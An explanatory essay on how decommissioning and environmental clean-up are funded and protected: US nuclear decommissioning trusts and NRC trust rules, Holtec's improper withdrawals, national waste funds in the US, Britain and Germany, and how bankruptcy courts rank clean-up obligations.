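The NRC found no shortfalls among the 94 operating reactors in its latest review. At the end of 2024, the trusts for 70 of them already held at least the sum the NRC requires at closure, although many of those reactors had decades left to run. In 2008 only 14 of 104 had reached that point.

Two of the projected balances fall short of the requirement. The fund for Perry in Ohio should reach $652 million by closure, against a minimum of $697 million. The fund for Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania should reach $415 million, against a site-specific estimate of $921 million. The NRC still judged both adequate because it also considers what a fund can earn during decommissioning, which may take up to 60 years. At 2 per cent a year, $415 million would take about 40 years to grow to $921 million if the owner spent nothing in the meantime.

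Callan's 2025 survey found that the trusts held $100 billion in 2024, almost exactly the total estimated cost of decommissioning. This is a stricter comparison than the NRC's, because many of the estimates include storing spent fuel and restoring the site. The trusts of investor-owned utilities held 103.7 per cent of their estimated costs, while those of public power utilities held 76.4 per cent. Many public utilities invest more cautiously, and six of the 14 that gave details held no shares. Public utilities can also recover later costs from their customers.

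The high balances come mostly from the stock market. Contributions in 2024 were $163 million, about a sixth of one per cent of the money in the trusts. Share prices had risen by 58 per cent over two years, and the typical investor-owned trust had 64 per cent of its money in shares. Funding fell from 97.4 per cent of estimated costs in 2021 to 83 per cent in 2022, when both shares and bonds lost value. It recovered within two years, but a trust that had to pay for dismantling a plant in 2022 would have sold its investments at the low prices.

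### Longer licences and postponed work

Extending a plant's licence gives its fund more time to grow. In the $1 billion example, suppose the NRC extends the licence in year 25, from 40 years to 60. The $530 million in the fund will grow to $1.06 billion by year 60 at 2 per cent, so the owner can stop paying immediately. If the plant still closes in year 40, the fund will hold $714 million instead of the full $1 billion it would have reached if the licence had not been extended and the owner had kept paying.

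A licence extension strengthens a fund only if the owner keeps contributing or the plant runs for the extra years. The NRC's *Decommissioning Funding Assurance* (2009) explains that the agency does not count licence renewals that an owner only hopes to get. It does count approved renewals, although they do not oblige the owner to keep the plant open.

Owners made similar assumptions in 2009. The decommissioning fund for Duane Arnold, Iowa's only nuclear plant, had a shortfall that year, but the plant's managers told Radio Iowa that the money would not be needed for a long time because they planned to run the plant for 25 more years. By the end of 2024 the plant had closed, at least nine years earlier than planned. Its fund held $694 million against a remaining cost of $744 million, and decommissioning was expected to finish in 2080.

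As that date shows, an owner can also gain time by putting a closed reactor into safe storage, leaving the fund invested and dismantling the plant decades later. In the example of closure in year 25, the $530 million would reach $1 billion after about 32 years at 2 per cent. If storage cost $5 million a year, it would take about 50 years. If storage were free, but the price of dismantling rose 1 per cent a year faster than inflation, the fund would need about 64 years to cover the work, longer than the 60 years the NRC allows.

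Waiting lets much of the radioactivity decay, so workers can dismantle the plant with less exposure. The Associated Press' *Funds To Shut Nuclear Plants Fall Short* reported that owners of 19 plants had approval to leave reactors idle for as long as 60 years, and warned that the idle plants could pose safety and security risks. People living nearby bear those risks long after the plant has stopped producing power, along with the risk that the trust's investments do badly or the owner disappears. Burns and colleagues used the fairness principle that the generation that benefits from a plant should pay its costs. A full trust satisfies that principle even if the work happens later, but delaying the work so that an underfunded trust can grow satisfies it only if the expected returns arrive.

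### Vermont Yankee and early closure

Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014, nearly four years after the NRC had extended its licence to 2032, because its owner, Entergy, had decided that the plant was no longer profitable. Entergy sold power in competitive markets, so it could not charge captive customers for any shortfall in the plant's decommissioning trust. It at first planned to leave the reactor in storage for decades, but in 2019 it sold the plant and its trust to NorthStar, a demolition company that agreed to dismantle the plant much sooner.

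At the end of 2024 the plant had about $114 million available for radiological decommissioning, and the remaining work was expected to cost $72 million. The NRC lists 2030 as the completion date. So far the early closure has not left the public to pay for decommissioning, but the work is unfinished and the $72 million is an estimate.

Callan describes a wider trend of private companies buying closed reactors, along with their licences, liabilities and funds, in the hope of making a profit. A buyer that works quickly saves years of spending on guards and maintenance, and it can profit if the job costs less than the previous owner expected. If the job costs more, the public depends on the buyer's other resources.

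Other closed plants have reached very different positions:

| Closed reactor | Available funds, $ million | Remaining radiological cost, $ million | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal River 3 | 331 | 77 | 2026 |
| Vermont Yankee | 114 | 72 | 2030 |
| Pilgrim | 485 | 212 | 2031 |
| Fermi 1 | 3 | 28 | 2032 |
| Duane Arnold | 694 | 744 | 2080 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 633 | 892 | 2081 |

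Of the 21 closed reactors for which the NRC gives a balance, 15 had enough money to cover their expected costs. Fermi 1 relies on a $35 million guarantee from its owner, DTE Energy. Three Mile Island 1 and Duane Arnold have time for their funds to grow. If a plant closes early and its fund is short, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to make up the difference, taking the owner's finances into account. That flexibility may prevent a bankruptcy, but an owner cannot know in advance how strict the NRC will be, and may expect leniency.

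### The restart of Palisades

Palisades, in Michigan, closed in May 2022, almost nine years before its licence was due to expire. Entergy transferred it to Holtec for decommissioning, but in late 2023 Holtec began seeking approval to run it again, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status*. The plant returned to operational status on 25 August 2025 but had not yet restarted when Nuclear Engineering International reported on the NRC's annual assessments in 2026.

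The restart put off dismantling and left the trust in place. At the end of 2024 the trust held $569 million, against an estimated remaining cost of $412 million. If it grew at 2 per cent a year and Holtec neither added nor withdrew money, it would reach about $644 million by March 2031, when the current licence expires. The NRC's order *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025) approved a new operator but left Holtec Palisades as the owner of the plant and the holder of the trust.

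Part of that money will reimburse Holtec for costs it has already incurred. Holtec reported $143 million of decommissioning-related costs for 2022 and 2023 but had withdrawn only $23 million by the end of 2023. It plans to withdraw the other $120 million in 2040 and 2041 so that the money can stay invested until then. Subtracting that amount from the 2024 balance leaves $449 million, a much smaller margin over the estimated cost. The costs include $62 million for managing spent fuel, which the NRC had given Holtec special permission to charge to the trust.

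Three campaign groups alleged that Holtec had used the trust to prepare for the restart. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* rejected that claim in August 2025. Inspectors had found no withdrawals specifically for the restart, but they had found about $57,000 of improper spending, which Holtec repaid, and further improper withdrawals in 2024.

The owner of a closed plant can charge some upkeep to its trust, because the site has to stay safe until dismantling. The same upkeep also preserves a plant that its owner hopes to restart. The inspectors left open when such an owner must begin paying for it, which the NRC had not decided. In December 2025, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, listed the return of closed plants to operation among the agency's most serious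 challenges for the following year.

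## Who holds the money and who may spend it

A company can record a future clean-up cost in its accounts without setting aside any cash. The entry, called a provision, reduces reported profit, but the company may already have spent the money on another power station. A segregated trust holds the cash outside the company, and its terms state who may invest it, who may withdraw it and whom they must tell first.

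### The 2002 trust rule

State utility commissions used to oversee the terms of most US decommissioning trusts because they also approved the charges that funded the trusts. When states opened power generation to competition, that oversight could lapse at plants whose owners no longer had regulated rates. The NRC at first handled this plant by plant. In a 2000 order approving a licence transfer that involved PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, it barred material changes to the trust agreement without prior notice and required whoever directed the investments to act as a prudent investor would. In December 2002 the agency published standard terms in the Federal Register, to take effect a year later. NRC (2003) clarified that owners could keep any conditions already in their licences.

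The terms are now in 10 CFR 50.75. For owners without regulated rates, the NRC requires the following:

- The trustee must be a government agency or an institution that a state or federal agency regulates and examines, and the account must stay in the United States.
- Until decommissioning is complete, the money can pay only for decommissioning and the fund's own running costs, unless the owner moves it to another accepted form of assurance.
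- The trust may not buy securities of the owner, of any other reactor owner or of their affiliates. It may hold index funds and other broad funds, but no more than 10 per cent of its assets may end up in nuclear companies this way.
- The owner and its affiliates may not manage the investments or direct them from day to day, except for funds that simply track a market index.
- Before any payment outside the decommissioning process, other than running costs, somebody must give the NRC 30 working days' written notice. If the NRC objects in that time, the trustee may not pay.
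- The same notice and right of objection apply to any material change in the trust agreement.

The ban on investing in the owner matters most if the owner fails. Suppose a $500 million fund has 40 per cent of its money in its owner's shares. If the owner goes bankrupt and the shares become worthless, the fund drops to $300 million just as it becomes the only source of money for the work. The NRC extended the ban to other nuclear companies to stop the industry from investing its decommissioning money in its own members' securities. A serious accident or a long fall in power prices could hurt all these companies at once.

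Companies objected to the limits on managing investments, arguing that they understood the liability better than an outside manager, had the financial expertise, and shared the trust's interests. The last claim is doubtful for an owner close to insolvency. Such an owner can stop contributing if a risky investment pays off, but the public bears the loss if it fails and the owner goes bankrupt. The NRC made an exception only for index funds, which leave little room for such bets and cost less to run in-house.

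Utilities that charge federally regulated rates face a similar limit. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rules let a utility give the trustee an overall investment policy, but only in writing, and bar it from choosing individual investments. Each trust agreement still needs checking. RadWaste Monitor reported that the NRC asked Holtec to clear up a "conflict" in its agreement for the Indian Point plant in New York. The agreement appeared to let the company direct investments.

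The notice requirement drew the most comments on the proposed rule. Some companies said that an independent trustee had no reason to pay for the wrong things, and that contractors would not want to wait 30 days for money the NRC might then refuse. They also pointed out that the NRC had found no case of improper payment and did not have enough staff to read contractors' invoices.

The NRC kept the requirement for advance notice of withdrawals made before a plant closes. It applied this requirement even to utilities with regulated rates, because some might withdraw money without their rate regulator's knowledge. But it dropped the requirement for ordinary decommissioning withdrawals after closure, reasoning that other rules already covered them. This made sense for a project with thousands of bills, but it meant that the NRC would get no advance warning of these withdrawals during the years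 when owners spend most of the money.

### Withdrawals in stages

The rules that cover spending after closure are in 10 CFR 50.82, which eCFR's *Termination of license* gives as it stood in July 2026. They release the money in stages, so that an owner cannot spend much of its fund before it has estimated the cost of the whole job. For the large Midwest reactor whose formula minimum was $561 million, the stages work out as follows:

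| What the owner has done | Further share of formula amount it may use | Sum, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Started planning, even while the plant is running | 3% | 17 |
| Certified that the plant has closed and the fuel is out of the reactor, submitted a closure report, and waited 90 days | 20% | 112 |
| Submitted a site-specific cost estimate | The rest | 432, if the fund holds exactly the minimum |

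The closure report, formally the post-shutdown decommissioning activities report, describes the planned work and its schedule. The owner must submit it within two years of closing the plant. The NRC publishes it, invites comments and holds a public meeting near the plant, but the owner does not have to wait for approval. Since the report must include a site-specific cost estimate, an owner can go from the 3 per cent limit to having access to the whole fund in about 90 days.

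At every stage, spending must also be for legitimate decommissioning. It must leave enough money to put the reactor into safe storage and keep it there if something unexpected happens, and it must not stop the owner from making up any shortfall.

After submitting its site-specific cost estimate, the owner must report each year what it has spent, what remains in the fund and what the rest of the work will cost. If the balance, with growth of up to 2 per cent a year above inflation, will not cover that cost, the owner must provide more financial assurance. This works like the revision of a mine's bond and has the same weakness, because a closed plant has no income from which to pay.

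### Exemptions for spent fuel

The NRC's definition of decommissioning excludes storing used fuel and restoring the rest of the site, so an owner needs an exemption to pay for either from the trust.

The NRC's *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC; Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station* (2019) shows how the agency decides. Holtec was taking over the closed Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey and expected these costs, in 2018 dollars:

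| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Radiological decommissioning | 618 |
| Managing spent fuel | 225 |
| Restoring the site | 41 |
| Total | 884 |
| Trust balance at the start of 2019 | 848 |

Without the exemption, the trust would have held $230 million more than radiological decommissioning required. The exemption raised planned spending to $36 million above the opening balance, so investment returns had to cover the difference. NRC staff calculated that a real return of 2 per cent over 17 years would be enough. They concluded that restricting the surplus would burden Holtec without making anyone safer, and they also let it withdraw the money for fuel and site restoration without prior notice. The previous owner, Exelon, had obtained a similar exemption the year before.

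The argument is reasonable if the estimates are right. But the surplus also served as a reserve. If the radiological work cost 10 per cent more than planned, Holtec would need another $62 million, and by then it might have spent the reserve on fuel storage.

Two years later, the NRC's *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2021) gave Holtec the same exemption from prior notice, effective when it took over the plant. Owners can often recover fuel storage costs by suing the federal government, which promised to take the fuel but has not. Neither 50.75 nor 50.82 requires an owner to return that money to the trust.

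Owners have also looked for other uses of the trusts. According to an NRC notice, one asked to move investment earnings regularly into accounts for costs outside the NRC's definition of decommissioning, without telling the agency each time. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance on the Use of the Decommissioning Trust Fund* explains what an owner should submit if it wants to use the trust to dispose of large radioactive components while the plant is still running. Early disposal may save money later, but a running plant has its own income, and a trust's earnings in good years offset its losses in bad ones.

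The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Decommissioning Funds Program* reports that NRC staff have recommended adding a conditional option for spent-fuel costs to the rule. According to the NRC, staff sent the Commission a final rule in January 2024 on plants moving into decommissioning. The text in force in July 2026 contained no such option.

### The Holtec finding

In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found that Holtec had spent money from four closed plants' trusts on things other than decommissioning. The sums were $84,000 at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, $63,000 at Indian Point, $62,000 at Oyster Creek and $57,000 at Palisades.

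Decommissioning funds at the Pilgrim nuclear plant helped pay for Independence Day parades, Thanksgiving events and a Chamber of Commerce sponsorship, according to CAI's *Pilgrim Nuclear misspent $84K in decommissioning funds, feds say* (2024). Holtec called the spending an error. The NRC's *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC, Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station* (2024) attributed it to a lack of proper oversight and controls within the company. The agency classed the violation at Severity Level IV, the lowest of its four levels, and told Holtec to explain how it would restore the money.

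The Palisades case is less clear. WMUK's *An NRC report finds Holtec misused decommissioning funds at Palisades* (2024) says most of the $57,000 went towards recommissioning the plant, which is hard to reconcile with the NRC's later statement that inspectors had found no withdrawals specifically for the restart.

The $266,000 total is tiny. Pilgrim's share was less than 0.02% of the $485 million in its trust at the end of 2024. The delay in catching the improper spending is more worrying. Holtec began it at Pilgrim in September 2020, and the NRC issued its notice in February 2024, almost three and a half years later. Holtec also controls spending at several plants, so one weak accounting procedure can affect them all. Holtec Decommissioning International's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* covers Oyster Creek, Pilgrim, three reactors at Indian Point, Big Rock Point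 and Palisades. A later inspection at Indian Point found another violation involving trust spending. The NRC exercised enforcement discretion under a policy for violations that come to light because of earlier action.

The findings led the NRC's inspector general to hire Crowe, an accounting firm, to examine how the agency oversees the trusts. Crowe's assessment for the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found the oversight adequate overall, but much better at checking how much money is left than how it was spent. The NRC's financial analysts look mainly at whether a fund is large enough. The inspectors who visit closed plants ask about spending, but they have no financial training. The agency rarely uses its programme of spot checks.

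Crowe could compare actual with estimated spending in 62 annual reports from 2020 to 2024. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49 of them, and 11 of those gave no explanation. In seven of the 11, spending was at least 25 per cent over the estimate, the level at which the NRC normally investigates. An overrun in one year does not prove waste, because work may only have gone faster than planned. NRC staff told Crowe that owners' answers to follow-up questions usually settled the matter.

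Advance notice might not have revealed the spending on parades. Crowe read one of the notices the NRC still receives, and its only explanation was a general reference to radiological decommissioning. Two owners' licences require such notices, but NRC staff knew of only one of these owners.

Inspectors could tell that a parade was not a decommissioning expense because the definition of decommissioning is narrow. A trust for AI safety research would be harder to police. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell, so a company could charge much of its ordinary product development to the trust.

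### The US Nuclear Waste Fund

Owners need exemptions for spent fuel largely because the fuel has not been disposed of, although another fund was set up to pay for that. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the US Department of Energy agreed to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998. In return, the companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. A 1,000 MW reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner paid about $7.9 million a year and passed the cost on to customers. The whole industry paid roughly $750 million a year.

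The companies had no access to this money, but it went into an account inside the federal budget. The government invested the balance in its own Treasury bonds, so it borrowed the money and spent it on other things. The fees counted as income and reduced the reported deficit. But Congress had to approve any spending on a repository each year, and under the budget rules that spending competed with other programmes, so having money in the fund did not make it easier to spend money on waste. In 2012 a presidential commission recommended letting the programme use the fees as they came in.

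Political opposition was an obstacle as well as the budget, and more money would not have won Nevada's consent. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, and the state fought the project for decades. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, and in 2010 a new administration tried to withdraw the application.

State utility regulators and the industry then challenged the fee, which customers were still paying, in a federal appeals court. The law required the department to review regularly whether the fee matched the cost of disposal. In its review, the department estimated that the fund's final balance would be between a deficit of $2 trillion and a surplus of $4.9 trillion. The court called that range "absolutely useless" for judging the fee. In November 2013 it ordered the department to propose a fee of zero, and the charge ended in May 2014.

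Customers stopped paying into the Waste Fund, but the government still had to collect the spent fuel. By 2025 it had paid companies more than $11 billion for storing fuel it should have collected, and the Department of Energy expected to owe tens of billions more. Taxpayers cover these payments through a general federal account for legal judgments, while the Waste Fund holds about $50 billion and continues to earn interest. There was still no repository in January 2026, when the department invited states to express interest in hosting nuclear "campuses" that could include waste disposal, which put the search for a willing site back near its beginning.

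There is a democratic case for annual approval by Congress, because it lets elected representatives stop a project they come to think is unsafe or unfair. But the companies and their customers had no right to stop paying until a court gave them one, about sixteen years after the government missed its deadline.

### Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund

Britain's state-owned electricity boards made provisions for decommissioning but used the money in the business instead of putting it in a separate fund. When the government prepared to privatise the industry in 1989, investors were unwilling to take on the reactors and their uncertain costs, so the state kept them. From 1990 customers paid a levy to support Nuclear Electric, the state company that ran the reactors in England and Wales. Ministers defended the levy partly as a way to pay for old nuclear liabilities, but much of the money helped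 build a new reactor, Sizewell B. Taxpayers now pay most of the cost of cleaning up the oldest sites through the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which spends about £4 billion a year.

The government created a separate fund when it privatised the newer reactors as British Energy in 1996. The fund started with about £230 million, and the company made regular contributions. British Energy came close to insolvency in 2002, and the government rescued it. Under the restructuring of 2005, the fund became the Nuclear Liabilities Fund and received a right to 65 per cent of the company's spare cash. It could convert that right into shares. The government promised to cover any shortfall in the fund.

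The fund's main asset was a stake in the company whose reactors it would have to clean up, an arrangement that the NRC's rule forbids in the United States. Power prices rose, and the fund sold its stake in two stages for nearly £7 billion, the larger part when the French company EDF bought British Energy in 2009. If prices had collapsed, the stake would have lost its value when the fund needed it most.

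Even so, the fund was too small. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2022 that the expected cost of decommissioning had almost doubled in real terms since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. In March 2021 the fund had £14.8 billion, including £5.1 billion the government had just paid in. The government added another £5.6 billion in 2022.

The fund also earned low returns because for years it kept most of its money on deposit with the Treasury at short-term interest rates. The government used that cash and saved on other borrowing, so the top-ups partly returned what it had saved. But the arrangement made the shortfall hard to see until payment was due. A government that both borrows from a fund and guarantees it has little reason to insist on better returns.

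The fund held roughly £20 billion by the mid-2020s. EDF has extended the lives of its four remaining advanced gas-cooled stations, the type that makes up most of this fleet, to 2028 or 2030, which gives the money more time to grow. EDF finished removing the fuel from Hunterston B in Scotland in 2025, and the station was due to pass to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority in April 2026 for dismantling.

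### Germany's €24 billion settlement

German utilities also carried their nuclear liabilities as provisions, backed by power stations and other business assets instead of a separate fund. The government became more worried about this arrangement after it decided in 2011 to close all the reactors by 2022, and as low power prices weakened the companies. In 2016 a government commission recommended that the companies keep paying for dismantling their plants and packaging the waste, while the state took over storage and final disposal, along with the money for them.

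In July 2017 the companies paid about €24.1 billion into a new public foundation, KENFO. The sum included a surcharge of about 35 per cent on the basic amount. A company that paid the surcharge did not have to contribute more if disposal cost more than expected.

Requiring the companies to pay into a separate foundation while they still could protected the money from a utility's later decline. The foundation's money is also further removed from the yearly federal budget than the money in the US Nuclear Waste Fund. In exchange, the public took on the risk of higher costs for most of a century.

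A 35 per cent surcharge can disappear over several decades if the fund earns less than expected. Suppose the basic amount for a bill due in 50 years assumes a real return of 3 per cent, and the fund earns 2 per cent. Each euro grows to 61 per cent of what the planners expected. Even with the surcharge, the fund ends up 17 per cent short, before any rise in the cost of the work. KENFO invests in shares, bonds and other assets to reach the return it needs, and it lost about 12 per cent in 2022. It later recovered, and at the end of 2024 it held roughly the sum the companies had paid in, after several years of payments for storage.

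Delay is the larger risk, because each extra year means more spending on temporary storage, and the utilities no longer pay for any of it. German law set a target of 2031 for choosing a repository site. In 2022 the federal company that runs the search said the choice might come between 2046 and 2068, and a 2024 study for the federal waste regulator suggested 2074. The company plans to propose in late 2027 which areas to explore from the surface.

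It is too early to say whether the public got a poor deal. If a large utility had failed while the liability was only an entry in its accounts, the state might have been left to pay for disposal with far less than €24 billion. The companies also remain responsible for dismantling, where they control the work and have a reason to limit its cost.

### Safe money and unfinished work

Carefully written terms can stop a company from spending set-aside money on other things. After two decades of the NRC's rule, inspectors had found a total of a few hundred thousand dollars in improper spending at four plants, whereas Britain's electricity boards could spend their provisions freely. Governments are harder to restrain because they can change the law, borrow the balance or decline to approve the spending. An outside trustee with a duty to one purpose protects the money better than a treasury account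 does, and a separate public foundation falls somewhere in between.

Neither kind of protection ensures that the work gets done. The US Nuclear Waste Fund has tens of billions of dollars but no disposal site, while NorthStar is dismantling Vermont Yankee with a much smaller sum. NorthStar holds the licence, the plant and the trust, and makes more money if it finishes efficiently. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for disposing of the waste, needs Congress and, in practice, a state to agree, and it doesn't pay the damages for its delay from its own budget.

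## What bankruptcy does to clean-up obligations

A fully funded trust can still pay for clean-up after its owner fails. A clean-up duty with no trust or bond behind it has to compete with the company's debts for whatever money is left, and courts in the United States and Canada have disagreed about where it should rank.

A bankrupt US company usually either reorganises or liquidates. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, such as those of Alpha, Arch and Peabody, the company keeps operating, often with the same managers. In a liquidation, usually under Chapter 7, a trustee sells what the company owns and shares the proceeds among its creditors, and the business ends. A mining company that reorganises can carry on restoring its land, but if it liquidates, somebody else has to do that work.

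### How creditors line up

Filing for bankruptcy triggers an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits and debt collection so that creditors don't race to seize assets. Governments may still enforce safety and environmental law, so a regulator can order a bankrupt operator to stop polluting a river. But it generally cannot collect a money judgment from the operator. It can normally still collect on a surety bond, because the surety, the company that issued the bond, is not bankrupt.

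Secured lenders, whose loans are backed by collateral, are paid first when the trustee sells that collateral, and unsecured creditors share what is left. Suppose a company's assets sell for 60. The company owes 50 to a secured lender and 30 to other creditors, and its clean-up will cost 40.

| Treatment of the clean-up duty | Money for clean-up | Secured lender gets | Other creditors get |
|---|---|---|---|
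| Ordinary unsecured claim | 6 | 50 | 4 |
| First claim on all the assets | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Unsecured claim, with a surety bond of 40 | 40, from the surety | 50 | 4 |

With the bond, the surety takes the regulator's place among the unsecured creditors and gets back only 6 of its 40.

A trustee may also abandon property that would cost the creditors more than it could bring in. The property then usually goes back to the bankrupt company. This is sensible for a broken truck, but it would leave a leaking chemical tank with an owner that has no money to repair it.

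### When a duty becomes a debt

Bankruptcy can cancel, or discharge, most debts from before the filing. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered whether bankruptcy can also cancel a clean-up order.

William Kovacs ran a company that operated a hazardous-waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1979 he settled a pollution suit by agreeing to remove waste from the site, but he did not comply. Ohio then got a court to appoint a receiver, who took over the site and Kovacs's assets. Kovacs filed for bankruptcy before the receiver finished the clean-up.

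The court unanimously held that the clean-up duty had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, rejecting Ohio's argument that it was a duty under environmental law and not a debt. Under the Bankruptcy Code, a duty to do something counts as a debt if breaking it gives the other side a right to payment. Kovacs could not clean up the site because he no longer controlled it, and Ohio's lawyer conceded that the state wanted only money.

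Ohio weakened its claim by taking over the site. But leaving a polluter in control may preserve the duty to clean up without getting the work done, so regulators now have an awkward choice.

The court did not decide what would have happened if Kovacs had filed for bankruptcy before the state appointed a receiver. It stressed that the discharge did not protect Kovacs from prosecution, and that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey Ohio's environmental laws. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that state law largely determines property rights in a bankrupt's assets. A state can therefore strengthen its clean-up claims in advance by securing them with a lien.

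Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether bankruptcy discharges a clean-up duty that a company can perform only by paying a contractor. In *U.S. v. Whizco* (1988), the Sixth Circuit treated such a duty as a dischargeable debt when the debtor no longer had the property, according to *Apex Oil Decision*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view in 2009, in a case about Apex Oil, which had been through bankruptcy and argued that a federal clean-up order would cost it more than $150 million. The court held that the order was not a debt because it gave the government no right to payment, according to *Apex Oil*, a summary by the law firm Bracewell.

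The form of an obligation can matter as much as its cost. *Bankruptcy as Bailout* (Macey and Salovaara 2019) argues that bankruptcy judges in effect give clean-up orders priority, but treat claims convertible into money like ordinary contracts. This gives regulators a reason to issue orders even where a charge would be more efficient.

### Walking away from dangerous property

A year after *Kovacs*, the US Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey, and had accepted about 470,000 gallons contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic. The New York site would have cost more to clean up than it was worth, so the trustee abandoned it, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent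 about $2.5 million decontaminating it.

The court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The majority relied on older cases that limited abandonment, including one in which a trustee could not abandon barges that blocked a shipping channel. It presumed that Congress had kept those limits when it wrote the power to abandon property into the Bankruptcy Code.

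Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, replied that Congress had written no such exception, although it had written one for the automatic stay. He also argued that forcing the estate (the bankrupt's remaining property) to pay for a clean-up would put the state's costs ahead of other creditors' claims. He believed Congress had not meant abandonment hearings to settle who gets paid first.

The majority did not answer that point directly. It left open whether New York could recover its $2.5 million as a cost of running the bankruptcy, which would rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts. It also called its exception "a narrow one", limited to imminent and identifiable harm. Leaking tanks of toxic oil clearly qualify, but a mine that may pollute a stream in twenty years might not. Even where the exception applies, keeping a site in the estate adds no money for the clean-up.

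### Redwater's disowned wells

Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019, in a case about Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company. Alberta makes companies plug their wells and restore the land. Its regulator compared the value of each company's licensed assets with the estimated cost of closing them, and required a deposit or some other remedy if the ratio fell too low. According to the judgment, Redwater's ratio stayed above the minimum until the company was already in receivership, so it never paid a deposit. Like the financial tests for self-bonds, this test could trigger too late to secure money for the clean-up.

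When Grant Thornton took over as receiver in 2015, Redwater owed its lender, ATB Financial, about C$5.1 million. Redwater had 127 wells, pipelines and other facilities, of which 72 were inactive or spent. Grant Thornton kept 32 of the 127, including the 17 most productive wells, and disowned the rest. It planned to sell the good wells to repay creditors and leave the disowned sites without cleaning them up.

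The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this plan by five votes to two in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019). The majority held that federal bankruptcy law protects a trustee from having to pay for clean-up personally, but does not release the bankrupt company's estate from the obligation. It also held that a regulator enforcing a public duty is not a creditor. Plugging the wells would benefit the public, and the province stood to gain no money. The duty was therefore outside the usual order of payment, and the money from selling Redwater's assets had to go to clean-up before any creditor was paid.

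Ohio had taken over the work and sought repayment, but Alberta's regulator had not. An independent non-profit, the Orphan Well Association, handles abandoned wells in Alberta, and the majority thought it too uncertain that the regulator would do the work itself and seek repayment. A regulator that does the work itself might therefore still turn the duty into a debt. The two dissenting judges thought federal law did let the trustee disown the wells, and that the province's orders were in substance claims for money.

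The majority noted that Redwater's only substantial assets were affected by environmental damage. That left some doubt about whether clean-up also has priority over assets unrelated to it, an issue raised in a later Alberta case about the owner of several gravel pits, described on the legal site Mondaq. Priority also cannot make the assets worth more, and cleaning up Redwater's disowned sites would have cost millions of dollars more than the sites were worth.

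### Does priority make credit dearer?

Putting clean-up first is likely to make borrowing more expensive. In the earlier example, it cuts the secured lender's recovery from 50 to 20. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the lender's expected loss rises by 1.5, so it needs about three percentage points more interest on its loan of 50.

Soon after the Redwater ruling, the credit-rating agency Moody's called it "credit negative" for oil and gas producers and their banks, National Observer reported. In Canadian Lawyer's *Credit curtailment, consolidation among impacts of SCC's Redwater decision*, insolvency lawyer Adam Maerov described a dramatic cut in credit and a rise in insolvencies. He said secured lenders no longer wanted to finance the winding-up of failed companies, because almost all the proceeds went towards closing wells. Five years after the ruling, even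 Keely Cameron, who had represented Alberta's regulator in the case, said struggling energy companies were hard to wind up without a buyer for everything (Bennett Jones, 2024).

The Apex Oil case provides better evidence than these lawyers' impressions. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, studied 563 listed US companies before and after the trial court's ruling of July 2008, which the Seventh Circuit later upheld. Among companies whose default risk was above their industry's median, interest rates rose 27.7 per cent more for heavy producers of the waste covered by the ruling than for the others. On an average rate of 3.1 per cent, the difference is about 0.86 percentage points, or $54 million a year on average liabilities of $6.3 billion.

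The same heavy polluters did more to prevent pollution and released less of the waste that the ruling covered. Their releases of other chemicals did not change, and neither did borrowing costs for heavy polluters with a low risk of default. Lehman Brothers failed seven weeks after the ruling, so the financial crisis may account for some of the rise in interest rates, but it is less likely to explain why only the pollution covered by the ruling fell.

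A rule that clean-up must be paid for before lenders are repaid is partly meant to raise interest rates for companies likely to leave a large clean-up bill. It gives lenders the same reason to watch the company that a surety has. But a surety sets its premium before it takes on the risk, whereas a court ruling also affects loans that lenders have already made. Redwater's lender, ATB, had less reason to complain about this, because it knew about the clean-up duties when it made the loan.

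### Moving the obligation first

Priority in bankruptcy helps only if the bankrupt company still has something to sell. In 2007 Peabody Energy turned some of its mines into a separate company, Patriot Coal. Patriot received 13 per cent of Peabody's coal reserves, 40 per cent of its healthcare obligations and $233 million of clean-up costs, according to Macey and Salovaara. A year later Patriot took on 12 per cent of Arch Coal's assets and 97 per cent of Arch's retiree and healthcare liabilities. It then had more than $2 billion of environmental and healthcare obligations that the two larger companies had incurred. Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015.

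Companies can have ordinary business reasons for splitting off older mines, and Patriot survived for more than four years before coal prices slumped. Peabody also agreed in 2013 to pay about $310 million towards the retirees' healthcare. But the uneven division left Patriot with fewer resources when prices fell.

Creditors can ask a court to reverse a transfer that left a company unable to pay its debts. The Bankruptcy Code generally covers transfers made in the previous two years, and most state laws cover about four. Patriot's first bankruptcy came four years and eight months after the spin-off. Macey and Salovaara want a longer period, because a company can plan around a short one when the clean-up is decades away.

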